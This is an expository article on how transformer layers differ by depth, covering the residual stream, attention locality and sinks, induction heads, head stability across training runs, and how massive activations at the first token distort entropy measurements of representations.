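# How transformer layers differ in function, and what this means for interpretability

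## What a transformer layer does and how its role can be measured

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Most of the model is a stack of layers that process the text one after another, from about a dozen layers in small models to a hundred or so in large ones. The layers have roughly the same design, but each has its own weights, the numbers that training sets, and after training the layers behave differently. This matters for interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network arrives at its output, because researchers who want to read or change a model's internal state have to choose a layer, and the result often depends on which one they choose.

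### From text to prediction

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. This vector is the token's embedding. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called the running vector the residual stream, a name still in use. The paper treats the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and is the only way layers affect one another. A layer "reads" the stream when it takes the stream as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

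Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, has several heads that work in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a query vector, and for that token and every earlier one it computes a key vector. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights form the head's attention pattern. The head then uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current token's stream. Attention is the only place in the model where information moves from one token to another.

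The second sublayer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. One matrix maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, a nonlinear function sets how strongly each neuron responds, and a second matrix maps the result back. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common picture in which each neuron adds its own fixed vector when it detects a particular pattern in the stream. In place of a single MLP, many recent models use a "mixture of experts", a set of many MLPs of which only a few run for each token.

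Before each sublayer comes a normalisation step, Norm, which rescales the vector to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a learned factor. Models that normalise what a sublayer reads are called pre-norm, and they include the Llama and Qwen families (open models from Meta and Alibaba) that much of the research uses. If h is the stream entering a layer, the whole layer is four lines:

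a = Attn(Norm(h))

h′ = h + a

m = MLP(Norm(h′))

h″ = h′ + m

The layer's write is a + m. This equals h″ − h, so a researcher can recover it by subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it. The same is true in the few model families, such as Pythia, that feed the same h to both sublayers.

After the last layer, the model applies Norm once more and multiplies the result by an unembedding matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

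### Why layers of one design learn different roles

A layer's position in the stack does not appear in the four equations, but it determines what the layer reads and which layers can read what it writes. The first layer reads only the embeddings. The thirtieth reads the embeddings plus what the previous 29 layers wrote. All later layers can read what the thirtieth writes, while no layer can read what the last one writes.

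Every layer can contribute directly to the output. The output step reads the residual stream only once, after the last layer, but the stream at that point is a sum, which lets Ferrando and colleagues expand the logits into separate terms for the embedding, every head and every MLP. Whatever layer 2 adds to the stream therefore reaches the output directly unless later layers cancel it. It can also affect the output indirectly by changing what later layers add, which the last layer cannot do because no layers follow it. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) keeps the final Norm in the formula as a scaling factor on every term. That factor depends on the whole stream, so changing one contribution slightly rescales all the others.

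The clearest case of a role that depends on position comes from the very small models that Elhage and colleagues took apart. These had one or two layers, with attention and no MLPs. In the one-layer models, most heads did crude copying. The two-layer models developed something better, which the team named induction heads. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "Curie" it writes a record that the preceding token was "Marie".
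2. At the second "Marie", a head in the second layer looks for positions whose record matches the current token. It finds "Curie", attends to it and raises the logit for "Curie".

The second head depends on information the first one writes to find its target, so the two could not swap places. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words usually follow others don't help. A two-layer model without MLPs is much simpler than a modern model, but the same team reports that large models form many induction heads that work the same way.

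What a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, and the stream has limited room. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the MLPs in earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons in total as the stream has dimensions. They saw hints that some attention heads and neurons clear space by writing the negative of what is already there. Clearing space is another job that is useful only in layers after the ones that filled it.

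In the newest large open models, some differences between layers are built into the architecture. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes a 43-layer model, V4-Flash, whose first two layers attend only to nearby tokens, while the rest alternate between two kinds of compressed attention. Of the 93 layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3, 69 use one attention mechanism and 24 use another, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. If two neighbouring layers in such a model behave differently, the cause may be the architecture rather than anything the model learned.

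### Why the raw size of a write misleads

The norm, or length, of the vector a layer adds to the residual stream is an obvious but imperfect measure of how much the layer does. The stream gets longer as layers add to it, so a vector of the same norm makes a smaller relative change in a later layer.

Writes of the same size turn the stream less as its norm grows. If the stream starts with norm 1 and every layer adds a write of norm 1 at right angles to it, then by Pythagoras each write adds 1 to the squared norm, so the norm after l layers is √(1 + l). The first write is as large as the stream and turns it by 45 degrees. After 3 layers the norm is 2, so the next write is half the size of the stream and turns it by about 27 degrees. After 99 layers the norm is 10, so the next write is a tenth the size of the stream and turns it by less than 6 degrees.

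Only the stream's direction matters to a sublayer, because Norm removes the stream's length before the sublayer reads it. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) work through the consequences in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. Writes that point partly along the stream make it grow faster than writes at right angles to it. If they all pointed exactly along it, the norm after 99 layers would be 100. Later layers could in principle keep up by making larger writes, but that takes larger weights, which are penalised by weight decay, a standard part of training. Without the stream's length, a layer also can't adjust its write to a particular token, so at best it can match the average token.

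Real models roughly follow this prediction. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, divided the norm of each write by the norm of the residual stream it is added to, using Llama 3.1 70B and ten school-level maths problems. The ratio held steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. A smooth square-root curve would show neither the drop nor the late rise, so training has clearly shaped the profile as well. The ratio was steadier in the Qwen 3 models, and Qwen 3 32B reversed the pattern, with early layers contributing less than late ones.

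The same team measured the angle between each write and the stream. A write at right angles to the stream adds something new, one that points along it strengthens what is there, and one that points against it erases what is there. In Llama 3.1 70B, much of the first half of the layers mostly erased, and the second half mostly strengthened. The team acknowledges that the angle is harder to interpret when a write erases one thing and adds another. It is still more informative than comparing the stream before and after a layer, because those two vectors are nearly parallel at every layer, which makes every layer appear to do little.

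A few entries of the stream can also distort the measurement by growing extremely large, usually at the first token. Researchers call these massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that, because of Norm, such an entry can become huge with little effect on what the next layer computes. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), massive activations can dominate the norm while staying roughly constant across inputs. A plot of raw norms may therefore mostly show the size of a few entries that carry almost no information about the text.

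Model designers think the growth wastes the later layers, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists a range of remedies. One of them, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies each block's input by 1/√(l + 1), the exact inverse of the growth in the worked example. Other remedies replace the plain sum. In *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each layer takes its own weighted mix of earlier outputs, with input-dependent weights. Kimi (2026) built the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 on this scheme. DeepSeek-V4 widens the stream fourfold and mixes the four parts again at every layer. In these models, subtracting the stream before a layer from the stream after it no longer isolates the layer's contribution, so this method, which works for Llama and Qwen, would need reworking.

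### Relative depth

Models differ in their number of layers, so a layer's index alone doesn't show how far through the model it is. Researchers usually compare layers by relative depth, the layer's index divided by the number of layers. Layer 20 has a relative depth of 0.47 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers, and 0.33 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 61.

There is some evidence for comparing layers by relative depth. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which was trained independently. The maps predicted best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread a similar computation over more layers. The experiment covers only one pair of models from one family, so this evidence is limited.

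Conventions for counting layers also vary. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) counts the attention part and the mixture-of-experts part as separate layers when it groups outputs, so eight of its "layers" are four by the usual count.

"Early", "middle" and "late" have no agreed boundaries. Csordás and colleagues split the layers into two halves because several of their measurements change near the midpoint. Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had earlier proposed four stages. Qwen 3 32B fits the two-half split badly, because its layers seem to start combining information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. A claim about "the middle layers" is hard to check or apply to another model unless it includes layer numbers.

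### Four instruments

Most of the evidence on what layers do comes from four techniques, each of which measures something different. An example prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a competent model completes with "Rome".

A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer, for example to tell Italian landmarks from French ones. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer in a form the classifier can extract, though the model may never use it.

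The **logit lens** applies the model's output step to the stream at an intermediate layer. This gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing. Applying it at each layer shows where "Rome" first becomes the top prediction.

**Ablation** means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative, and measuring how the prediction changes. If "Rome" becomes much less likely without layer 12, the model was using layer 12 to predict it. Csordás and colleagues ablate whole layers by passing the residual stream on unchanged.

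**Activation patching** copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher might record the stream at "Colosseum", insert it at "Louvre" in "The Louvre is in the city of", and repeat this at each layer. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the model still uses the landmark's identity from that token after that layer. Csordás and colleagues use a similar erasure test, which replaces one token's stream at one layer with an average over many texts. On a simple arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, erasing a token changed the answer in roughly the first half of the layers and had little effect after that.

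The four methods can disagree about the same layer without any of them being wrong. For example, a probe might find the landmark's country at layer 30 even though patching at that layer no longer changes the answer, because earlier layers have already copied the relevant information to the final token.

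## How attention patterns change with depth

An attention pattern is one of the easiest parts of a transformer to inspect, since it is only a table of weights from each token to itself and to earlier tokens. But a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 patterns for every text, so researchers usually reduce the patterns to one or two numbers per layer and plot those against depth. Which numbers they choose can affect their conclusions: one team concluded that attention is most local in the early layers, and another that the sharpest local patterns appear in the last few.

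### Three measures

Take a text of T tokens, numbered from 0. Token 0 is usually BOS, a special token that marks the beginning of the text. Let α(t, j) be the weight that a head places on token j when it updates token t.

The local share is the weight on the k tokens just before the current one, averaged over the text:

local share = (1/T) Σₜ [α(t, t−1) + α(t, t−2) + … + α(t, t−k)]

The row entropy, also called the mixing score, measures how widely a head spreads its attention:

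row entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ α(t, j) log α(t, j)

Attention entropy is 0 if every token attends to exactly one token, and highest if every token attends equally to everything it can see. For an even spread over 100 tokens, the entropy is 4.6 using natural logarithms. Dividing by that maximum puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention while contributing little information, and it is usually BOS. A head's sink score is its mean attention to BOS. A layer's sink rate is the share of its heads whose score reaches a threshold, here 0.3:

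sink score = (1/T) Σₜ α(t, 0)

sink rate = (heads with sink score ≥ 0.3) / (all heads in the layer)

Four simplified heads show how the measures differ. The values are for the 100th token of a text, with k = 5.

| Where the head looks | Local share | Entropy (0 to 1) | Weight on BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly at all 100 tokens | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Only at the previous token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only at the current token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
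| Only at BOS | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of these heads have zero entropy although they do different things. The weights also add up to one, so attention to BOS leaves less for the local share. The sink rate counts a head with 31% of its attention on BOS the same as one with 99%, so a layer with a sink rate of 1 could still be sending most of its attention elsewhere.

### Where attention is local

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) plotted the share of attention that goes to the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens in each layer. Heads in early layers strongly favoured nearby tokens, and attention became steadily less local in deeper layers. They attribute this to early layers joining tokens into words and names, the first of four stages they propose for the whole model. They also found a head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that seems to do this joining. In this head, when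 the last four tokens of an input form a single word, such as "refurbishments", the final token attends most strongly to the word's first token, but it doesn't do this when the input ends in unrelated tokens.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, describe a different sequence. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, attention is diffuse, with mixing scores of about 0.7 to 0.75 (values that only make sense on the 0-to-1 scale). The score then drops abruptly to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the sink rate rises, reaching nearly 1 in several models. In about the last 15% of layers, sharp patterns appear, with heads attending to the previous or current token. The main comparison covers six models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. The curves were similar for code and ordinary prose.

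The attention sinks start at a fixed layer in each model, regardless of the text. In Pythia 410M, this is layer 5. The sinks depend on the massive activation at the BOS token. Removing the MLP output that creates this activation in Llama 3 8B reduced the sink rate from at least 0.85 to 0.

So the early layers are local in one account and diffuse in the other, and the late layers are either the least local or sharply local. The disagreement about early layers mostly disappears on inspection, because a head can be both. Suppose a head sees 100 tokens and puts 80% of its weight evenly on the nearest 16 and the other 20% evenly on the remaining 84. Its local share for those tokens is 0.8, which is very local, but its entropy is 0.78 of the maximum, which counts as broad mixing. Entropy depends on how many tokens share the weight and takes no account of where they are. (It also depends on the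 length of the text. With 1,000 visible tokens, a head that puts 80% on the nearest 16 scores 0.59.)

The disagreement about late layers is harder to resolve, but part of it probably comes from averaging over heads. For example, if 4 of a late layer's 16 heads attend only to the previous token and the other 12 attend only to BOS, the layer's average local share is 0.25. An early layer in which every head puts 40% of its weight on the last few tokens averages 0.4, so it appears more local, even though the late layer has the sharpest local heads. Something like this seems to happen in real models. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues plotted every head by its attention to BOS and to the current token, deeper heads shifted towards BOS, but heads that attended to the current token, or to both, also appeared in the middle and late layers. A measure of attention to preceding tokens wouldn't count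 a head that attends to its own token as local, however sharp its pattern is.

Lad and colleagues do not say whether they excluded BOS from their averages. If they included it, the growth of attention sinks would lower the share of attention going to nearby tokens in deeper layers, even if the rest of the attention stayed just as local.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, tested that possibility on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They found that 57% of all attention went to the first token, and over 97% in some heads, though little of this attention occurred in the initial layers. When they excluded it, the average distance in tokens spanned by the remaining attention was still greatest in the deepest layers. Attention to the first token therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in this model. But they used single sentences,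 averaging 28 tokens, and found large differences between heads in the same layer.

GPT-2 also handles position differently from most current models. It adds a learned vector for each position to the embeddings, while Llama, Qwen and Pythia use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the queries and keys so that their dot products depend on the distance between tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found sharp attention patterns in late layers mainly in models with RoPE. The mixing score rose again in the last layers of Bloom 1.7B, the only one of their six models without RoPE. One model is weak evidence for an effect of RoPE. Position encoding also can't explain the conflict with Lad and colleagues' findings, since most of the model families they studied use RoPE too.

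Most likely, deeper layers contain more attention sinks and more long-range heads, and a minority of very sharp local heads appear near the end. One could check this directly by dropping BOS, rescaling the remaining attention weights, and reporting each head's local share with and without the current token.

### Attention weights and contributions to the prediction

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found that recency bias grows with depth in all four models they tested (GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B), which seems at first to favour late locality. They slid a ten-word window along each text, so that every word appeared once at every position, and used layer conductance to estimate how much the residual stream at each position contributed to the next-word prediction. This method gradually scales the input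 up from zero and, as the stream at each position changes, multiplies that change by how sensitive the prediction is to it.

In early layers, the last two of the ten positions received 30 to 40% of the attention, compared with 20% if it were spread evenly. By the final layer, nearly all of it went to the last position. Shuffling the words of a text barely changed these distributions.

The conductance curve shows that information relevant to the prediction gathers at the last token as depth increases. It doesn't show which positions late heads attend to. A late head could fetch information from the far end of the text, and the last position would still come to dominate as the information arrived there. The model reads its next-token prediction from the last token's stream, so no other position can affect the prediction after the final layer, and the paper describes the final-layer result as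 expected.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that sinks halt mixing in the middle layers, since a head that attends to BOS adds almost nothing to the stream. But Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, found that other tokens contributed most in those layers. They traced 23 wrong answers by Qwen3-0.6B backwards through its 28 layers and split the influence on the final token into three parts: BOS, the other tokens, and a remainder from the final token itself. Excluding BOS, the other tokens supplied about half of the influence in layers 9 to 18, more than in the early layers, where the final token dominated. The influence of BOS was largest in the late layers.

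This is a small sample from a small model, limited to errors that a simpler analysis had failed to explain. Still, it is a reason to doubt that mixing stops. A layer's average mixing score can be low even when a few heads move a lot of information, as long as most of its heads attend mostly to BOS. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that the strength of the middle-layer sinks varies with the prompt, while the early mixing hardly changes. That would be consistent with some heads being idle on most texts and active on particular ones.

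### Types of head and where they occur

Researchers have also classified individual heads by what they do, which avoids averaging over a layer. GPT-2 small's heads have been studied most thoroughly, largely because of work by Wang and colleagues in 2023 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) rechecked the head labels in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* and gave the heads' positions, counting layers from 0 to 11. Duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated token to its earlier copy, are in layers 0 and 3. Two of the strongest previous-token heads are in layers 4 and 5. The heads that copy the right name to the output are in layers 9 and above.

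Some of this order follows from what each head takes as input. A duplicate-token head only compares tokens with each other, and the embeddings contain enough information for that. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, as in the two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues. Yamagiwa and colleagues found signs of this dependence in the weights of GPT-2 small, without running text through the model. They measured the overlap between the residual stream directions that one head writes to and those that a later head reads for its keys. Some of the largest overlaps were between the previous-token heads in layers 4 and 5 and the induction heads.

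Vig and Belinkov had already noticed the previous-token head in layer 4. Its attention pattern hardly varied with the content of the text, yet it matched grammar best of all 144 heads, with 42% of its attention weight joining words in a direct grammatical relation. It scored so high because neighbouring words are often grammatically related, so it would have been wrong to label it a "syntax head" based on that score. The same study also found a rough ordering by content. The five heads that most favoured determiners, such as "the", were all in the first four layers, and the five that most favoured proper nouns were all in the last three.

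### Induction at different depths

Induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated sequence, are the clearest example of one type of head changing with depth. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, using a visualisation tool that Anthropic released in May 2026. They scored each head by how strongly it attended from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. They found induction heads at all depths. The early ones often copied literally, while those in the middle layers were "fuzzier" and matched related but not identical items, such as words with the same meaning in two languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" and "uncle".

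In literal induction, as in the "Marie Curie" example, the head matches one exact token and copies another. One fuzzy head in Haiku 3.5 matches sounds instead. In one poem, a line ends in "dream" and a later line in "gleam":

1. The stream at the line break after "dream" contains a feature for a line break that follows an "ee" sound.
2. At the end of "gleam", the stream contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line. The head's query matches the key at the earlier line break, and the head attends there.
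3. The head copies the line break, and the model becomes more likely to end the line.

The matching is fuzzy, but the copying works as in literal induction. The team identified these features with a crosscoder, a network that represents the activations of several layers as a sum of learned features.

The score that Luger and colleagues used to find induction heads counts only exact repeats of a token, as they acknowledge. A plot of that score by layer would therefore understate induction in the middle layers, where much of it is fuzzy.

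### Why middle-layer patterns are harder to read

The HeadVis case studies also include an early head with three easily spotted jobs. It joins the pieces of split words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It joins the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776". It also attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs. The word-joining job resembles that of the head Lad and colleagues found in Pythia, so two quite different models both have early heads that reassemble words. Even for this head, the HeadVis team couldn't learn everything from the attention patterns. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head responded strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986, which nobody had guessed from the examples.

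Two middle-layer heads were much harder to describe. Earlier researchers had named one of them for selecting the answer to a multiple-choice question, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also responded to sentiment labels and to speakers in a dialogue, and its activations formed one continuous cloud. The team isn't fully convinced, but its best guess is that this head has a single, very general job, which is to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat.

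To test the other middle-layer head, the team wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, although one was in another country. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. But in ordinary text, some of the head's attention made no sense at the level of tokens. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, for example, it attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a".

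This happened because an earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian organisation, and had written features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a". The place head was responding to those features. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected if the head detects places that don't belong together.

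The deeper the layer, the less a token's stream represents that token alone. In the first layer, a head that attends to "a" reads the embedding of "a". Twenty layers later, a head attending to the same position reads whatever earlier layers have stored there, which may come from anywhere earlier in the text. The attention pattern still shows which position the head reads, but you can no longer infer what the head finds there from the token at that position.

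In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured this effect in BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. They compared each head's attention with two estimates of influence on the head's output. Attention correlated strongly with the influence of the streams entering the layer, at above 0.85 in 90% of heads. The influence of the original input words was spread far more evenly than attention, especially after layer 4. BERT isn't a modern language model, but the mixing of information between positions that causes this mismatch happens in any transformer.

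Four heads in one model can't show how common these patterns are, especially since Luger and colleagues chose heads that looked interesting. But after browsing many more, they say that middle-layer heads are typically less readable.

### Stability across training runs

A head type is more useful to interpretability if it reappears after retraining. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads reappear by repeatedly training 26 small GPT-2-style architectures from different random starting weights. They trained models with 2, 4 or 8 layers 50 times each, and 12-layer models, the largest at 124 million parameters, 5 times each.

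Heads have no fixed order within a layer, so head 3 in one training run may correspond to head 7 in another. To match heads, the team gave two models the same 100 prompts and computed the cosine similarity between attention patterns for every pair of heads in the same layer. A head's stability is its similarity to its best match, averaged over all the other runs. A value of 1 means every run contains a head with the same pattern.

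In an 8-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was at a relative depth between 0.4 and 0.8. Allowing heads to be matched across layers changed little. The best match for most heads was still at the same depth, though heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

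Some of the dip may come from the measure itself. Heads in early and late layers were more similar to others in their own layer, which makes a good match in another run easier to find. Two heads that both attend mostly to the first token match almost perfectly, even if neither does anything. Heads in middle layers were the most distinct from one another, so each has fewer chances of a good match. Stability also fell sharply with longer prompts, and the longest were only 50 tokens, so 0.70 shouldn't be taken as a general figure.

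Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. The residual stream was more stable than the heads in all of these models. Independently trained models may therefore build similar representations but divide the work differently among their heads, so a middle-layer head described in one model may have no single equivalent in another. Larger models could behave differently, but this is hard to check because it would mean training a model with billions of parameters 50 times.

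### Models whose layers differ by design

Nearly all the measurements above come from models in which every layer can attend to the whole preceding text. Many newer models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mix several kinds of attention, so measurements of their attention patterns partly reflect the models' design.

Sliding-window attention, which limits each token to a fixed number of recent ones, tends to raise the local share and affects the sink rate even more. Suppose the window is 128 tokens and the text has 1,024. Only the first 128 tokens can attend to BOS, so a head's sink score can't exceed 128/1,024, or 0.125. That is below the threshold of 0.3, so the layer's sink rate is 0 regardless of where its heads attend within the window. The maximum entropy is also lower, because each token can attend to at most 128 tokens.

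Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the sink rate jumps up and down from one layer to the next in GPT-OSS, a pair of open models from OpenAI whose layers alternate between full attention and a local window. They suggest that heads lose access to BOS in the windowed layers and regain it in the full ones. BOS sinks still appear, mainly in the middle layers, even though every head has a learned "skip" option that might have made them unnecessary by taking up attention without assigning it to any token. Because of this option, the weights on real tokens don't add up to one, so local share and entropy aren't directly comparable with those of other models unless rescaled.

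Rahimi and colleagues saw a similar zigzag in the early layers of GPT-Neo, a 2021 model that alternates local and full attention. The zigzag appeared in the contribution of the first words in the window, and they too attributed it to this alternating design. They restrict their conclusions to full attention and warn that their method needs adapting for windowed or sparse layers.

Linear attention is a bigger obstacle because it has no attention pattern in the usual sense. A linear-attention layer keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token, instead of computing softmax weights over all earlier tokens, so none of the three measures applies without a substitute for those weights. In a model that combines linear and full attention, a plot of sink rate or entropy by depth covers only the full-attention layers, and the gaps between them can be several layers wide. For any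 of these hybrids, it is safer to compare layers of the same kind at different depths.

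## How representations change with depth

Attention patterns show which positions a layer draws on. The vectors in the residual stream, often called the layer's representations, hold what the layers have built up so far. One way to compare layers is by how many directions a text's token vectors spread over. In many models this number drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers near the end. In some models most of the drop comes from a single token, so it does not necessarily show that the model is condensing the text.

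### Measuring spread with entropy

Stack the stream vectors of a text's tokens into a matrix X, with one row per token. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions in order of importance. The first is the direction along which the tokens have the most total squared length, the second has the most of what remains, and so on. The squared singular value σⱼ² is the total squared length along direction j. Dividing it by the sum over all directions gives that direction's share, pⱼ, and matrix-based entropy is the entropy of these shares:

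pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

H(X) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

If all token vectors point the same way, one direction has the whole share and H is 0. If 100 token vectors of equal length are at right angles to one another, each of 100 directions has a share of 0.01 and H is log 100, or about 4.6. Papers often divide H by its maximum to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. Unlike attention entropy, this measure doesn't use attention weights.

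Low entropy means that a few directions hold nearly all of the squared length, which is what "compression" means in the literature. Compression in this sense need not lose information, because two tokens might differ only along a direction with 0.1% of the squared length, and a later layer could still read the difference.

### The valley in the middle layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) computed this entropy at every layer of three models on Wikipedia text. In Pythia 410M, a decoder (a model that predicts each token from the ones before it), entropy dropped strongly in the middle layers. In BERT, it stayed high throughout. In Mamba 370M, which processes text with a recurrent update instead of attention, entropy varied less across layers than in Pythia. The drop in Pythia deepened over training and was larger in bigger Pythia models, up to the 1-billion-parameter version.

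The team also used each layer's output as a text embedding, a vector that represents a whole text, on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Skean and colleagues explain the drop as an information bottleneck, in which a decoder's middle layers keep only what is relevant to predicting the next token. BERT sees the whole text at once, so it has less need to discard information. Two experiments on Pythia 410M fit this explanation. Repeating tokens in the prompt sharply lowered entropy in the middle layers, as if the model were removing redundancy. Replacing tokens with random ones raised entropy mainly in the first few layers, as if later layers filtered out the noise.

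The comparison with BERT is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT also normalises the residual stream itself after every sublayer. This keeps all tokens' norms similar, whereas in Pythia one token's norm can grow much larger than the others'.

Skean and colleagues also found that the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers were only mildly compressed before the model added them to the residual stream, and that the sharp drop appeared after the addition. They suggest that the residual connections filter out noise, but a very large value that one early layer had left in the stream would produce the same pattern.

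### How one token can cause the drop

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the drop to exactly such a value, the massive activation at BOS. They prove that one sufficiently long vector forces the entropy down, whatever the other tokens contain. Let M be the squared norm of the BOS vector x₀, and R the sum of the squared norms of all the other tokens. Let θᵢ be the angle between token i and BOS. The quantity α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with BOS:

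α = (1/R) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ

The theorem is then:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

σ₁² is the largest total squared length along any direction, so it is at least the total along the direction of BOS. BOS contributes M to that total, and each other token contributes its squared norm times cos² θᵢ. The other tokens' contributions add up to αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

The squared norms of all tokens sum to M + R, so the top direction's share is at least (M + αR)/(M + R). Suppose a text has a BOS token of norm 100 and 100 other tokens of norm 1. Then M is 10,000 and R is 100. Even if the other tokens are all at right angles to BOS, so that α is 0, the top direction's share is at least 10,000/10,100, or about 99%.

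Only the ratio of M to R matters, so a model can reach the same state in different ways. Most models in the study lengthen the BOS vector. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with very large norms, and the early layers shrink every token except BOS.

In the six models of the main comparison, entropy fell at the same layer where the BOS norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Layer-to-layer changes in the BOS norm and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. The BOS norm's correlation with the sink rate was weaker, at 0.58.

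The ablation that removed the attention sinks in Llama 3 8B also gives causal evidence that the first-layer MLP's write at BOS lowers entropy in the later layers. Without that write, entropy there stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the BOS norm was at most twice that of other tokens. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up over several layers. Removing one stage of this buildup partly reversed the compression, and removing every stage reversed it completely.

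The sinks are less closely linked to the massive activation than the entropy is. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), sinks and the massive activation are connected in Llama and Qwen models because normalisation turns the BOS vector into a sparse vector that is almost the same for every text, which gives heads a fixed target. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the massive activation starts. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw sinks persist in some models after the compression ended, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a training method that suppresses massive activations without removing the sinks.

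### What remains without BOS

The theorem explains why entropy falls, but it also implies that the measurement is nearly useless for studying the other tokens. In the example above, if the 100 ordinary tokens are all at right angles to one another and to BOS, so they are as varied as possible, the normalised entropy of the full matrix is about 0.02. If they are instead 100 copies of one vector, still at right angles to BOS, it is about 0.01. Without BOS, the entropies in these two cases are 1 and 0. A value near 0.02 is therefore compatible with ordinary tokens that haven't been compressed at all.

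The obvious remedy is to leave BOS out and measure again. Delisle and Tan (2026) did this at a middle layer of several models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They pooled token vectors from many Wikipedia passages, subtracted the mean and computed the share of variance along the top direction. Leaving out the first token of each passage reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, so that one position accounted for almost all of the top direction's dominance in these two models.

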